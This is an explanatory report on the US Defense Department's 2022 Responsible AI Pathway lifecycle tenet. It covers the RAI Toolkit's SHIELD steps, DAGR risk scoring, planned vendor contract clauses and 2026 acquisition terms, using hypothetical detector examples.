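# Risk management across the AI product and acquisition lifecycle in the US Defense Department's 2022 Responsible AI Pathway

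## What the lifecycle tenet asks the department to do

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022 as a plan for putting its ethical principles on artificial intelligence into practice. The plan has six parts, called tenets. The third, "AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle", covers how the people who build, buy, field and use an AI system should look for risks, starting before the system exists and continuing for as long as anyone uses it.

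DoD calls the whole approach responsible AI, meaning the design, development, deployment and use of AI in line with the five principles. The approach was meant to encourage adoption as well as restraint. Commanders will not use a system they do not trust, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, explains that the Pathway expected trust to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption.

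### From principles to tasks

DoD adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a federal advisory committee of technology experts, had recommended them the previous October after 15 months of consultation. They cover combat and non-combat functions alike, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the full wording. In brief:

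- **Responsible:** DoD personnel exercise judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- **Equitable:** DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its entire life.
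- **Governable:** engineers design systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves.

Some of the principles already apply well after purchase. DoD cannot meet the reliability principle with a single test before delivery, and the power to deactivate a system matters only once someone is using it. Traceability requires work from the start of a project, because a team that kept no record of where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct one later. But DoD did not specify in the principles which office should do any of this, or when.

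Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, addressed that in a memo dated 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. In it, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and set the six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI "ecosystem" of outside partners, and the workforce. Hicks also created a working council from across the department and told it to write an implementation plan. The final version was due in 150 days, and a separate report on building responsible AI into acquisition and supply chain risk management was due in 120.

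The final plan should therefore have been ready in October 2021, but Hicks did not sign it until June 2022. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’*, the 47-page Pathway added a goal to each tenet of the memo. It also divided the work into 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned them to named offices.

Hicks had asked for timelines too, but the Pathway gave less detail on those. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* reported two deadlines, both for the officials leading responsible AI in DoD's components (the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies). They had six months to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, and a year to report their best practices, failure modes and ways of mitigating risk. Where the Pathway gave no date, the office responsible for the task was to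 set its own. That makes sense for a plan covering organizations as different as the Navy and a mapping agency, but it means nobody can tell from the Pathway alone whether many of its tasks are late.

### What the third tenet says

The Responsible AI Pathway takes its description of the lifecycle tenet directly from the 2021 memo. DoD is to develop tools, policies, processes, systems and guidance so that its many parts apply responsible AI consistently to a product throughout its acquisition, using "a systems engineering and risk management approach". Systems engineering here means designing and maintaining the model, the equipment around it and the people who operate it as one system. A model that performs well on its own can still fail in an aircraft whose sensors produce a different kind of image.

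The Pathway added the goal of exercising appropriate care over the lifecycle. The department is to consider potential risks from the outset of a project, and to mitigate them and reduce unintended consequences, while still developing AI at the pace that national defense strategy demands. The tenet therefore calls for speed as well as care, but its wording does not settle what a program manager should do when the two conflict.

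### Two lifecycles that do not line up

The tenet's title refers to two lifecycles. The Pathway divides the AI product lifecycle into four phases: design, develop, deploy and use. In the acquisition lifecycle, DoD decides to buy something, contracts for it, accepts delivery and then sustains it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit of how DoD buys AI, describes a very similar set of phases. In design, a team works out the concept of the system. In development, it collects and processes data, builds one or more models and validates the result. Deployment involves piloting the system and checking that it complies with regulations. In monitoring, the operator continuously assesses the system's effects and retires the system if necessary. These phases often repeat and need not come in order. For example, the team can go back to collect more data if a problem is found in use.

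DoD built its acquisition processes around hardware, and GAO calls them "typically linear and time-consuming". That is tolerable for a truck, because a truck in its third year of use has the same design that inspectors accepted, and most of what changes is wear.

Ordinary software already fits that model poorly, and AI fits it even less well. Programmers write traditional software as fixed instructions that produce the same result each time, whereas an AI system learns its task from examples. GAO gives the example of a system that recognizes submarines in video. Developers train it on images labeled as submarines, perhaps from different angles, and staff check which of its identifications are right in order to improve it. The system's abilities depend on those images, and its developers may not know how it will behave on images unlike them.

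Suppose that DoD buys such a detector, tests it in one sea and accepts it. A year later, the aircraft carrying it move to colder water with different light and vessels. Even though no one has changed the software, its error rate may have risen above what the test measured, because the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Engineers call this drift. The natural remedy is to retrain the model on new images, but DoD has not tested the retrained model.

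The tenet treats the two lifecycles together because decisions made at purchase determine what the department can do with a system years later. GAO interviewed 13 companies with experience of AI. One said a buyer that intends to take over a model has to plan the handover of the data and the training and evaluation infrastructure, or it will be unable to maintain the model. Others advised planning for the cost of retraining and the conditions for retiring a system. A buyer has to make these decisions about risk before there is any evidence from the field.

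DoD had begun to loosen its linear acquisition process before the Pathway appeared. In January 2020 it set up the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which offers six acquisition routes to suit a system's characteristics and risk. An acquisition official told GAO that the preferred route for AI was the software one, which is built for rapid, repeated delivery with users actively involved. But officials from two of DoD's technology offices had warned against rushing out a minimal first version of AI meant for combat operations, because a learned system can behave unexpectedly once deployed.

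### The nine lines of effort

Nine of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort belong to this tenet. Lines 3.1.1 to 3.1.3 cover the acquisition lifecycle and are for the people who write solicitations and contracts. Lines 3.2.1 to 3.2.6 cover the development lifecycle and are for the people who build and manage AI projects.

The Pathway directed the department to create an Acquisition Toolkit of solicitation language, evaluation criteria and contract clauses. The work on development led to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary set of assessments and tools for project teams. The names are easy to confuse, but a program office could use either toolkit without the other.

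Carol Smith of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, summarized the tenet for engineers in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022). Smith's slides highlight continuous engagement with responsible AI, assessment of bias and other potential risks, and planning for mitigation, so that teams test and act on what an assessment finds. Smith says all systems have some bias because people collect the data and build the system for a reason. Teams should look for bias that is unintended or harmful, which they can only do if they have written down what the system is for.

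The lifecycle idea predates the Pathway. RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022) recounts that the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that works with commercial technology companies, published guidelines for contractors in November 2021, arranged by planning, development and deployment. The Pathway's sequence goes one phase further, to use, the phase in which the submarine detector drifted.

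### Effort in proportion to risk

Under the tenet, a team identifies what could go wrong, evaluates how likely and serious it is, and mitigates it, perhaps by changing the design, narrowing the permitted use or adding a human check. The team then repeats these steps, because changes to the system and new data alter the risks. For the submarine detector, requiring an analyst to confirm each sighting reduces the harm from false alarms but creates a new risk that tired analysts will come to approve whatever the screen shows them.

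Applying this cycle in full to every project would waste effort, so the Pathway scales the work to each project's technical maturity, sensitivity and risk.

A first example is a basic research project in which a laboratory trains a model on public photographs of ships to study a new learning method, with no operational use planned. A long assessment of battlefield consequences would be guesswork, because the project has no operators or mission. It would still be worth recording where the photographs came from, what the model is for and where it performs badly, since this takes little effort now and somebody may later want to build on the work.

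A submarine detector about to go aboard patrol aircraft is a mature system. Its data may be sensitive, and an error could misdirect a crew. Proportionality therefore requires evidence that the detector works within its defined use, trained operators, a way to switch it off, monitoring for drift, and a named party responsible for retraining. If nobody can say who will notice when performance falls, the detector is not ready to field, even if it scored well in tests.

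A project's maturity does not determine its risk. A fully mature program that sorts office invoices may need only modest scrutiny, while an early experiment on intelligence records may need strict handling from its first day. A project's rating also changes when its purpose does. If the Navy adopts the laboratory's ship model for a real system, the project needs a much more thorough assessment, which builds on the brief paperwork from the research phase.

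A team has to judge how risky its project is to decide how hard to look for risks, so a team that underestimates the risk at first will do less of the searching that might correct its judgment. Repeating the assessment helps if teams follow through.

The Pathway also counts inaction as a risk. If the department declines to field a system, it keeps using the existing method, which has errors of its own. For example, if crews searching by eye miss more submarines than crews using an imperfect detector, delaying the detector means missing more submarines. Including this risk seems clearly right, since a comparison that lists only the dangers of the new tool is incomplete. But the argument is easy to abuse, because the people running a program usually see the benefits of moving fast vividly and can easily discount a failure that hasn't happened yet. The tenet gives no formula for weighing one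 against the other. A team that invokes the risk of inaction should at least report how well the existing method performs.

### Where testing and requirements come in

The lifecycle tenet overlaps with tenet 2, which covers testing, and tenet 4, which covers setting requirements, but each addresses a different question. The goals in the table below follow Smith's summary, and the last column applies them to the submarine detector.

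| Tenet | Goal | Work it covers | For a submarine detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Warfighter trust | Operators gain justified confidence in AI | Training, a framework for test and evaluation, real-time monitoring, defense against adversarial attacks | How often does it miss, and can the crew tell when it is unsure? |
| 3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle | Appropriate care from the outset | Assessing risk and bias, planning mitigation, acquisition guidance | Given what is known, should DoD buy it, limit it, change it or retire it? |
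| 4. Requirements validation | AI that matches operational needs while addressing relevant risks | Testable and reusable requirements, and a repository of them | What must it detect, in which conditions, and with what error rate? |

The second and fourth tenets both depend on the third. Government testers can examine a vendor's model properly only if the terms of purchase give them access to it, and monitoring is of little use if no one is responsible for acting on an alarm. A requirement binds a vendor only once it is in the contract, and the risk assessment should reveal which requirements are needed, such as one for performance in cold water. The third tenet also depends on testing, because a risk assessment without test results is mostly opinion.

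### Who carries it out

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office leads DoD's work on AI, coordinates the effort by issuing policy and tools, and each component carries out the lines of effort that the Pathway assigns to it. GAO describes this arrangement as centralized guidance with decentralized implementation. According to CDAO officials, one of the first lines of effort that DoD completed was for components to designate or hire someone to lead responsible AI.

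One practical reason to divide the work this way is that no central office could know the operating conditions of each of the 378 AI use cases DoD reported as of February 2026. The people flying patrol aircraft know about conditions such as cold water. But the Pathway leaves the components to identify the resources, staff and expertise for their own lines of effort, so the care a project receives depends partly on what its parent organization is willing to spend.

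When the CDAO's office took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, who had signed the Pathway. In August 2025 DoD moved the office down a level, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The office kept its responsibility for guiding responsible AI across the department.

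## The Responsible AI Toolkit and how it tracks a project's risks

Line of effort 3.2.1 of the Pathway required a toolkit for people who develop AI products. It was to include guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), project management templates, data and model cards, and risk management frameworks.

DIU had written its guidelines for companies building prototypes for DoD, with questions for each phase of the work. In planning, the company and its government partners define the task, choose performance measures and a baseline, and find out who owns the data and where it came from. They also identify the users and a responsible mission owner, consider what harm the system could do, and decide how to roll it back if it fails. In development, they plan how to stop people from manipulating the data or the model's output. They also decide who will monitor performance, who may change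 the system, and how outsiders could audit it. After deployment, they keep checking that the task and the data still match and that no new harms have appeared.

Companies can worry about answering such questions frankly. DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* describes a vendor that had concerns about disclosure. DIU promised to keep the vendor's worksheets confidential and to ask permission before sharing anything, unless the law required disclosure. DIU also explained that it wanted a description of the metrics used in training and deployment, and that source code was neither necessary nor sufficient. This satisfied the vendor, but DIU still recommended protecting companies that disclose problems from legal or contractual penalties.

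Data cards and model cards are simpler. A data card is a short standard record of where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, and what it is suitable for. A model card records a model's purpose, how it performed in tests, and where it fails. CSIAC's *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a presentation from a DoD information center, lists both among the tools for tracing data sources and model limitations. Someone who inherited the submarine detector three years later could learn from its data card that all the training images came from one sea.

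### What CDAO released in 2023

MeriTalk reported that CDAO first issued the Responsible AI Toolkit in September 2023 as a document for DoD employees only. CDAO released an interactive version to the public on 14 November.

According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the toolkit's designers drew on sources including DIU's guidelines and two from outside the Defense Department: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

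The Toolkit consists of assessment questions and a list of about 70 tools for acting on the answers. Most of the tools are open-source software. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* offers them as illustrations without endorsing any, and DoD staff still need the usual approval to install them. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* gives the example of a team applying the governability principle to an object detection project. That principle includes the ability to detect unintended consequences, so the Toolkit points the team to software that estimates the model's uncertainty or flags images unlike those the model was trained on.

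Each question has tags for the roles it concerns, such as program manager, data engineer or privacy specialist. The tags show who is responsible for the answer, who is accountable for it, who supports the work, and whom the team should consult or inform. A program manager therefore doesn't need to know everything about a program or guess which expert to ask. On a very small team, though, one person may hold several of these roles and answer without a second opinion.

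CDAO labels some questions as gates, which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage. The team often has to decide for itself what counts as settled, including any numerical threshold, because CDAO expects the project's staff to know the field best.

### The six SHIELD steps

The Toolkit's core assessment has six steps whose initials spell SHIELD. A list of statements of concern connects the steps. Each statement describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, with its estimated likelihood and impact. The team prioritizes each statement, proposes mitigations and chooses how to measure whether they work.

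In the first step, *set foundations*, the team looks up similar projects and past incidents. It works out which laws and policies apply, names a senior person accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks, and defines the intended use and its limits. It also checks whether suitable data exist. In its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, CDAO tells teams to write down why they judged each law or policy applicable.

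In the *Hone operationalizations* step, the team turns aims into things it can measure. It translates what operators need into functions, and then into technical specifications. It assesses risks, including indirect effects and unintended uses, and writes the statements of concern. CDAO's summary of SHIELD lists these statements under the first step, but its detailed instructions put them here. Every concern and mitigation then needs benchmarks for success and failure. The team also examines its data for gaps, stale material and biased labels, and asks whether AI can do anything that a simpler tool could not. By the end, it should have a worksheet of concerns and an up-to-date data card.

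The third step, *improve and innovate*, happens mainly during development. The team applies the mitigations and may look for improvements beyond the minimum requirements. It updates the project's documents to show what it changed.

To *evaluate status*, the team tests how well the system withstands difficult conditions and measures each concern against its benchmark. It repeats the tests in an operational setting on the hardware operators will use. It also trains the users and checks whether the training worked. A later team can compare its own test results with those from this step.

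Under *Log for traceability*, CDAO says the team should set up a way to report incidents and find their root causes, consider protections for whistleblowers, and arrange audits of the system, its components and its users. The team also updates the statements of concern, risk assessments and cards before the system enters use.

The last step, *detect via continuous monitoring*, lasts as long as the system is in use. The team watches for falling performance and changes in how and where people use the system. It retrains the model when necessary, plans for the system's retirement, and records lessons for other projects to consult in their first step.

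### How DAGR scores a risk

SHIELD relies on a separate guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, to find and rate the risks. The guide sorts them into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. A single subject, such as suppliers, can fall under several of these. A security flaw in a supplier's software is a technological risk, while a supplier's shortage of workers is an economic one.

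DAGR also gives an order for dealing with risks: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources, and how the model operates. Data comes first because bad data undermines everything built on it. A team has to return to the earlier risks as the project changes.

To score a risk, assessors first define what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then place its probability in one of four bands: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81% and above). A table converts each combination of consequence and probability into a number. For example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. The team then decides whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and scores the remaining risk. If mitigation makes the same event very unlikely, the score falls to 4.

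The team adds up the remaining scores under each heading. Decision makers set the acceptable limits. In DAGR's example, every risk scores below 6, each heading's total is below 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. If a system exceeds the limits, the team should refer the fielding decision to a higher level.

When one system influences another, assessors also add part of the first system's risk total to the second's. For example, if the first has a social risk total of 7 and assessors judge that it has 30% influence over the second, they add 30% of 7, or 2.1, to the second system's social total. If the influence runs both ways, they repeat the calculation in the other direction, perhaps with a different percentage.

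These numbers are less precise than they look. Chances of one in a thousand and one in six fall in the same band, so an extreme consequence scores 4 in both cases. The totals also grow with the number of risks a team writes down, which makes a thorough team look worse than a careless one. The scores are probably most useful for comparing one risk before and after mitigation. CDAO warns against treating DAGR's questions as go/no-go criteria.

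### A hypothetical detector for drone imagery

Suppose a team is building software to find military trucks in drone video, so that analysts know where to look. The case and its figures are hypothetical.

The team first records that the detector's labels alone are not grounds for choosing a target and names an accountable officer. One statement of concern reads: "The detector may label civilian vehicles as military trucks, and a commander may act on the error." The team rates this as likely and extreme, for a score of 12. It plans to add more civilian vehicles to the training images and have an analyst confirm every label. It expects these measures to make the event very unlikely, which lowers the score to 4.

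That is below 6, but DAGR's illustrative limits also require zero risk of harm to people, which a detector like this could hardly meet. A team that adopted those limits would have to refer the fielding decision to someone more senior.

The team decides to measure the share of "military truck" labels that are wrong, which must be no more than 5% for the project to proceed. It could reduce false labels by making the detector apply the label less readily, but the detector would then miss more real trucks, so the team records why it chose its balance between the two errors. According to the data card, most images came from military training ranges.

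The team tests the detector on 1,000 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It finds 900 of the trucks and mislabels 10 of the civilian vehicles as military. About 1% of its labels (10 of 910) are therefore wrong, and it passes easily. The model card records the result and the mix of vehicles.

The drones then fly over farmland, where they film 20 military trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. The detector is just as accurate as before. It finds 18 of the trucks and mislabels 20 of the civilian vehicles as military, so more than half of its 38 labels are now wrong.

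Under the monitoring plan, a second analyst rechecks a sample of labels every week and soon finds the problem. The team again rates the concern as likely, which returns its score to 12. The accountable officer suspends use over farmland and orders a new test with a realistic mix of vehicles. The team updates the model card and adds the case to the shared lessons.

A team could have caught this much earlier with one of the questions in the second step, where CDAO has teams consider whether their data represents the setting in which they will deploy the system. A careful team would have answered no, but a hurried one could have answered yes, and the Toolkit does not require anyone outside the team to check the answer.

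### A process that binds nobody

The main objection to the Toolkit is that, as CDAO says, it is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. A team can ignore it, carry on past a gate, or choose a threshold it already knows it can meet. CDAO explains that a team can also complete the assessment without an account and save the answers on its own computer, so the central office may never learn what the team concluded. CDAO's *Responsible AI* states that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles, but an optional self-assessment cannot guarantee that.

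The toolkit's designers let each project select the questions that apply to it because DoD's AI projects vary. The methods are also immature. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) lists rapid technical change, workforce gaps and the early state of testing among the conditions DoD faces. A compulsory threshold written under those conditions could soon be out of date.

They also argue that teams have good reasons to use the Toolkit even when it isn't required. Its records can help a project through mandatory reviews, such as legal reviews and the security authorization it needs to operate. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show plans for consistency with the ethical principles and the Pathway, and a completed assessment could serve as evidence. If a project comes under scrutiny, its managers can quickly show what they did about a risk. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the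 DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presents this kind of assurance as a military advantage.

This argument is fairly strong for autonomous weapons, because the directive creates a demand for the records. It is weaker for the drone detector, which only advises analysts and may fall outside the directive. Tailoring the process also doesn't require making it voluntary, since DoD could make every high-risk project complete an assessment and still let each project choose the relevant questions. Mandatory assessments might well lead to box-ticking, but an independent check of a few important answers, such as the one about representative data, would make that harder.

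### The generative AI version and the state of the Toolkit in 2026

CDAO launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI on 11 December 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), this version turns an earlier DoD memo on the risks of generative AI into specific assessments and tools for project leaders.

Language models need their own treatment because their errors are harder to define and count. If a model summarizes intelligence reports, someone has to decide whether an omitted warning is as serious as an invented fact, and then read enough summaries to estimate how often each occurs. The same model can also draft orders or answer medical questions, which makes it more important for the team to state which uses it has assessed. The general Toolkit already includes one relevant check, which is whether the human feedback used to fine-tune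 a model has the same flaws as badly collected or badly labeled training data.

CDAO has continued to revise at least the Toolkit's presentation. By September 2025, Johnson's slides showed a rapid deployment version limited to the most essential questions, and a portal where teams could share tools and documents. The name has also changed from CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, with one version titled *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit* and another *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. The original wording offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the AI Assurance wording mentions only the risks, though both refer to the ethical principles.

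The AI Assurance page promises continuous updates. It refers to the department as "DoW", so it dates from September 2025 or later, but it doesn't show when CDAO last revised the questions. CDAO may have few people to revise them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows that a program that funded the Toolkit, among other work, fell from $9.3 million in 2025 to a request of zero for 2026. DoD was consolidating its responsible AI funding at the time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the Toolkit lost funding.

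CDAO has delivered some of what it planned in 2023. Its *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* provides templates for data cards and model cards and shows which role should fill in each field of the data card. Both templates come from a 2022 report by the nonprofit research organization MITRE. For project management, the site now lets teams save their work and collaborate in shared workspaces.

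CDAO planned to work with NIST during fiscal year 2024 to expand DAGR into a full risk framework specific to DoD, but it does not appear to have published one, and DAGR remains a voluntary guide. DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* partly fills this gap by covering security risks across an AI system's lifecycle, and it directs readers to use the Toolkit alongside it.

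## Acquisition guidance and contract terms for AI vendors

A project team that buys AI from a company needs the company's cooperation to answer many of the Responsible AI Toolkit's questions, and the contract determines how much cooperation the team can demand. Line of effort 3.1.1 therefore required a separate Acquisition Toolkit, with text that contracting staff could adapt for each purchase.

Some of that text was for use before the award. DoD uses solicitation language to tell companies what it will expect of them, so that they can price it into their bids. Evaluation criteria help officials choose between the bids, and the Pathway called for these to be testable. For example, evaluators can measure whether a detector finds 90% of the submarines in cold-water video, but not whether it is "trustworthy".

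The contract clauses were to cover five subjects:

- **Independent government testing:** DoD's own testers could examine the system instead of relying on the vendor's results.
- **Immediate remediation:** DoD could insist that the vendor fix a serious problem promptly, without first negotiating a new order.
- **Training and documentation:** the vendor would have to teach operators how the system works and where it fails, and hand over records such as a model card.
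- **Performance monitoring:** DoD could collect the information it needs to notice when a fielded system gets worse.
- **Data rights:** DoD could keep and reuse the data connected with the system, and perhaps give it to another company.

Contract clauses on monitoring, testing, remediation, and data rights are much more useful together than separately. If an AI submarine detector starts missing targets in colder water, monitoring reveals the decline, testing confirms the cause, and the remediation clause requires the vendor to fix the problem. If the vendor has gone out of business, data rights let another company retrain the model. With only a monitoring clause, DoD would know about the problem but still have to negotiate the repair.

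Lines 2.2.1 and 2.2.2, under the warfighter trust tenet, also concern vendors' duties. DoD can hardly train operators on a purchased model or protect it from attack without help from the company that built it.

### Buying routes and ownership

Line 3.1.2 called for expertise in the six routes of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which cover urgent needs, rapid prototyping and fielding, major systems, software, business systems, and services. The choice of route affects how easily DoD can use the clauses. If the Navy buys the submarine detector as software, it contracts directly with the developer. If the detector comes inside a new patrol aircraft, the Navy contracts with the aircraft manufacturer. Testers may then get access to the model only if the manufacturer put a matching clause in its contract with the developer.

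*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a similar problem in the Army. The Army tends to acquire AI as a component of a vehicle or aircraft program, whose managers plan the contract and tests around the vehicle or aircraft.

In its AI strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. An expert in the six routes now also needs to know which rules the board can waive, presumably including standard clauses that rest only on department policy.

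Line 3.1.3 dealt with intellectual property and lock-in, where a customer cannot change suppliers at a reasonable cost. DoD often negotiates "government purpose rights", which let any part of the government use the material for government work and share it with other contractors doing such work. In principle, the Air Force could then use a model the Navy had paid for.

Courtney explains why this often fails. Many AI contracts are for commercial products, and the government often accepts the vendor's standard license, which may limit use to one program, group of users or computing environment. Older contracts may also define the vendor's deliverables around a single service's program. If the Navy's license for the detector covers only patrol aircraft, the Air Force cannot load the detector onto its drones until lawyers have read the contract, and DoD may have to pay again.

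Courtney proposes a standard "Joint Deployment Rights" clause that would let every part of DoD use, modify, test and redeploy a model, but accepts that this would put off some vendors. The January strategy tells program managers to insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own components, which makes a model easier to replace. But the replacement still needs training data. If the first vendor owns all the labeled submarine images, for example, its successor has to collect new ones.

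DoD has reissued its general rules on ownership as part of a government-wide rewrite of procurement regulations. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* covers patents, data and copyrights in 104 pages. A contracting officer still has to work out which rights a particular AI purchase needs, which is the kind of judgment the Pathway was meant to support.

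### What DoD delivered

In 2023, GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on how its components should acquire AI. According to passages Courtney quotes, GAO concluded that DoD was "missing an opportunity" to buy AI consistently and in a way that accounted for AI's particular difficulties. It recommended that the secretary prioritize such guidance.

The Air Force already had its own guidance, the *AI Acquisition Guidebook*, written with MIT in 2022. It guides program managers from defining the problem to choosing a contract strategy and specifying what the vendor must deliver. It also calls for teams to examine the cause of a shortfall before they look for a solution, which may show that they don't need AI. Courtney considers it the most structured process available to program managers in any service. But program offices follow it inconsistently because it is a guidebook, not a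 binding instruction.

The Acquisition Toolkit took much longer. In September 2025, more than three years after the Pathway, CDAO still listed "an acquisition toolkit with standardized contract language" among the things it planned to add soon. In April 2026, Courtney recommended a binding instruction that would, among other things, require data cards and model cards as deliverables in AI contracts, and thought DoD could write one in 90 days.

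Individual contracts may well have included good clauses on testing or data in the meantime, but each office had to think of them, draft them and persuade the vendor to accept them. Offices buying their first AI system had the most to gain from standard text because they were the least likely to know what to ask for.

### A commercial model that keeps changing

The five clauses suit a detector that one company builds for one customer, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose commercial model. For example, DoD might buy access to a language model to summarize intelligence reports from a vendor that keeps its training data secret, sells the same model to many other customers, and updates it every month.

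DoD's testers can run this model without seeing inside it. However, a 2024 DoD testing manual, quoted by Courtney, requires the government's test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data", and testers cannot confirm that without knowing what the training data contains. Suppose they test the model on 200 reports, 60 of which were once online and ended up in the training data. If it summarizes 95% of those 60 correctly but only 80% of the other 140, it scores 84.5%. Analysts' reports are always new, so the model will summarize only 80% of them correctly. The testers could avoid the problem by using newly written or classified reports, which costs more but requires nothing from the vendor.

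The monthly updates are a bigger problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. By then, this vendor would have released at least three newer versions. DoD could negotiate a right to stay on the approved version and rerun a short set of tests before accepting each new one. But the January strategy makes a vendor's ability to deploy its latest model within 30 days of release a primary buying criterion.

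Courtney proposes varying the review with the risk. An automated check would clear low-risk office tools within 72 hours. If one service had already certified a tool that supports intelligence analysis, another could accept it after a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would still need a full evaluation. This seems sensible, but some service still has to be the first to certify an intelligence tool, and then decide how much of that work to repeat every month.

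Remediation would also differ. The detector's developer can retrain it on cold-water images without affecting anyone else. A company with a shared commercial model may be unwilling to alter it for one customer, and a change that improves intelligence summaries could make the model worse at other tasks. The clause would be more useful if it specified a result and a deadline, and let the vendor meet them by restoring an earlier version or adding a filter. DoD would also need the right to stop using and paying for the model until the fix worked.

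Vendor secrecy harms documentation most. Courtney recommends an "AI bill of materials", a set of records that accompanies each model. It would include the model and data cards, the model's training history, a list of any models it builds on, security test results, and the government's rights in each component. A vendor that refuses to discuss its training data would omit much of this information. DoD could ask narrower questions, such as whether the data included a particular set of public reports, or have a trusted third party inspect the records in confidence. Whether the vendor agrees will depend mostly on how much it wants the contract.

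DoD has more control over monitoring and its own data. It can have analysts check a sample of summaries each week if the system records which model version produced each one. It probably cannot obtain the model itself, but it can insist on keeping its prompts, test reports and the analysts' corrections. Those would let it run the same tests on a competitor's model, which would help protect it against lock-in and require little from the vendor.

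### New contract terms in 2026

In the January strategy, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered the acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a term, a vendor may not restrict lawful military uses of its AI. Companies often set such restrictions in their usage policies, and Hegseth wanted models free of any that "may limit lawful military applications".

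The deadline was 8 July 2026, but DoD does not appear to have published a standard clause. An undated legal note on LexBlog described the language as "not yet publicly released". DoD may have negotiated the same terms with companies individually. Claw Times, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, named seven companies that had agreed to identical "any lawful use" terms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If that is right, the lack of a published clause has made little difference to DoD's largest suppliers, but smaller companies cannot read in advance the terms they will have to sign.

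By contrast, the General Services Administration, the government's main civilian purchasing agency, dropped a requirement for vendors' AI to answer requests for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that commented on the agency's draft contract terms. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency then issued a policy its buyers could use immediately.

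A contract could include an "any lawful use" term alongside all five of the 2022 clauses, but the term would not replace them. The law may permit DoD to use a language model to help choose targets even if the model is bad at it. The term also covers only how DoD may use the model, and does not give DoD the right to retrain it or hand it to another company.

Hegseth also told CDAO to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Part of this is testable in the way the Pathway called for. A tester can find out whether a model left an inconvenient fact out of an intelligence summary by comparing the summary with the original report. Benchmarks are much harder to write for questions on which people disagree about values, because choosing a correct answer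 may itself be political.

A separate White House policy led to the contract templates of October 2026. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House told agencies to add terms to new purchases of language models and, where practicable, to existing contracts. The terms enforce two principles from an executive order by President Trump: models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

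John Tenaglia, DoD's principal director for contracting policy, issued the department's guidance in a memo on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three attachments. The first is a memo in which the office that needs the AI selects what the vendor must disclose. The second is solicitation language listing the documents that bidders must supply, and the third is language for the contract itself. Components must comply with the White House policy, but they can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. According to the guidance, a reseller will usually know less about a model than its developer does.

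The templates look a lot like part of the Acquisition Toolkit, but they have a different purpose.

| Terms | Main purpose | What the vendor must accept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 clauses | Find and fix failures throughout a system's life | Testing, repairs, training, monitoring and data rights | Still planned in September 2025 |
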